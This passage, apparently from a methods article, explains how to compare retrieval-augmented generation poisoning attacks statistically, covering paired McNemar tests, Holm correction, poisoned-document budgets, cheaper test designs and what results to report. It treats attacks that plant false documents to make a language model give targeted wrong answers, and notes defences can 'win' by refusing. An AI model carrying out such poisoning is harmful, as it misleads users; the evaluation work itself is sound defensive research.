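so the 95% interval is 5 points plus or minus about 10. The results are compatible with AuthChain being 5 points better or ToxicRAG being 15 points better.

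Testing both attacks on the same targets can narrow this. Questions on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, do not contribute to the gap. Let x be the number of targets on which only the first attack succeeds and y the number on which only the second does. With M targets, the gap is (x − y) / M, and *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives its standard error as

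√(x + y − (x − y)² / M) / M

In that study, which compared language models before and after fine-tuning, the paired standard errors were 18% to 91% of the unpaired ones. Pairing reduces the standard error most when both systems tend to fail on the same questions.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts. It assumes the attacks are equally strong, so that each of the x + y disagreements is like a fair coin toss, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The test has an exact version and a faster, approximate one. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the exact version when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

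The rates Lu and colleagues published are not enough to calculate x and y, and their runs may have used different questions. The table shows the possible results of a paired test if both attacks had been run on the same 100 targets and scored 88% and 83%.

| Overlap between the attacks' failures | Only ToxicRAG succeeds | Only AuthChain succeeds | 95% interval for the gap | Exact McNemar p-value |
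|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 5 | 0 | 1 to 9 points | 0.06 |
| Substantial | 8 | 3 | −1 to 11 points | 0.23 |
| No more than chance | 15 | 10 | −5 to 15 points | 0.42 |

Pairing could have cut the margin of error from 10 points to about 4, but even in the best case, the exact test would not have reached the usual 0.05 threshold. (The interval in the first row excludes zero because it uses the normal approximation, which is poor with only five disagreements.) A 5-point gap is hard to establish with 100 targets. If the attacks disagreed as often as in the middle row, a study would need about 340 shared targets for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap. With separate samples, it would need about 770 targets per attack.

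Larger gaps are easier to confirm. On Natural Questions, Zhao and colleagues found that MONOLOGUE beat CorruptRAG-AK by 82% to 65%. Only MONOLOGUE succeeded on 22 targets, and only CorruptRAG-AK succeeded on 5, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0015. Pairing the results by target narrows the interval on the difference from plus or minus 12 points to just under 10. On MS-MARCO, MONOLOGUE led AuthChain by 7 points. Only MONOLOGUE succeeded on 19 targets, and only AuthChain succeeded on 12, which gives a p-value of 0.28.

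The test counts the targets on which two attacks have different results, so both attacks must use the same targets, meaning the same questions paired with the same false answers. If the two lists share only half their questions, the test can use only that half, and it cannot be run from overall success rates alone. Publishing the outcome for every target lets others run the test later, including against attacks developed after publication.

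If the system answers each of 100 questions five times, the evaluator should average the results for each question before computing an interval, because the repeated answers reduce the noise in each question's result but are not 500 independent results. To compute an interval for the area under the curve, the evaluator can resample the questions at random, keeping each question's results at all budgets together. None of these intervals covers how much the results would vary if the attack wrote its documents again. Measuring that variation requires a second set of documents.

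A budget grid also multiplies the number of tests. Five attacks form ten pairs, so comparing every pair at five budgets takes 50 tests, and two or three would probably give p-values below 0.05 by chance even if all the attacks were equally effective. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Logic Hijacking of RAG*'s p-value of 0.0015 would become 0.075 if it were the smallest of 50. The correction need not change much when effects are large. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables, tested at every budget from one to five poisoned rows, and correcting over all 25 tests changed the outcome of only one. An evaluator can also name a few main comparisons in advance and present the rest as exploratory.

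### A cheaper design

The main objection to full grids is the amount of computation they require. Testing five attacks on three datasets, with 100 targets each, four language models, and four defences plus an undefended system, takes 30,000 answers at one budget and 150,000 at five. Each answer also needs a verdict from the judge, and a voting defence calls the model several times per answer. Nested sets reduce the number of documents that must be written, but the work of generating and judging answers still grows in proportion to the number of budgets.

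Many of those answers add little. A reasonable minimum is to run N = 1, N = k and any native budget in between, with one language model, undefended and with one defence. For the same five attacks and three datasets, two budgets would take 6,000 answers with 100 targets per dataset, or 18,000 with 300. Running the two leading attacks at the three remaining budgets on one dataset would add 3,600 answers, for a total of 21,600. That is about a seventh of the full grid, and the larger target sets make small gaps easier to detect.

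*Divide and Doubt* similarly varies the budget only on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, it compares attacks across three language models and nine system configurations at N = k = 5.

The smaller design cannot locate the budget at which one attack overtakes the other, and its results don't show how the attacks perform on other language models. It can also miss a peak in attack success between the lowest and highest budgets. For example, a filter that blocks the whole answer after catching one document may be most vulnerable at N = 2, so a test of such a defence also needs the small budgets.

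### What to report

| Quantity | Why it matters | What a reader cannot infer without it |
|---|---|---|
| N for every result, and each attack's native budget | Success usually changes with N | Whether a lead comes from the method or from extra documents |
| Questions, false answers and the outcome for each target | Paired tests need them | Whether two attacks differ by more than chance |
| Corpus, retriever and k | They determine the competition for places in the context | Whether N is large or small for that system |
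| Versions of the language model and judge, with judge errors for each attack | Both can change success at the same N | Whether a gap reflects the attacks or the scoring |
| Injected documents in the context, split into the target's own and others | The effective budget can differ from N | Whether an attack failed at retrieval or at persuasion |
| Document length, computing cost and access to the system | Equal N does not equalise them | What else the attacker had to spend or know |
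| Success at each N, with intervals | One point can hide a change of order | Which attack is stronger at another budget |
| For defences: refusals, accuracy without an attack and the false-alarm rate | A system can stop attacks by not answering | Whether the defence is usable |
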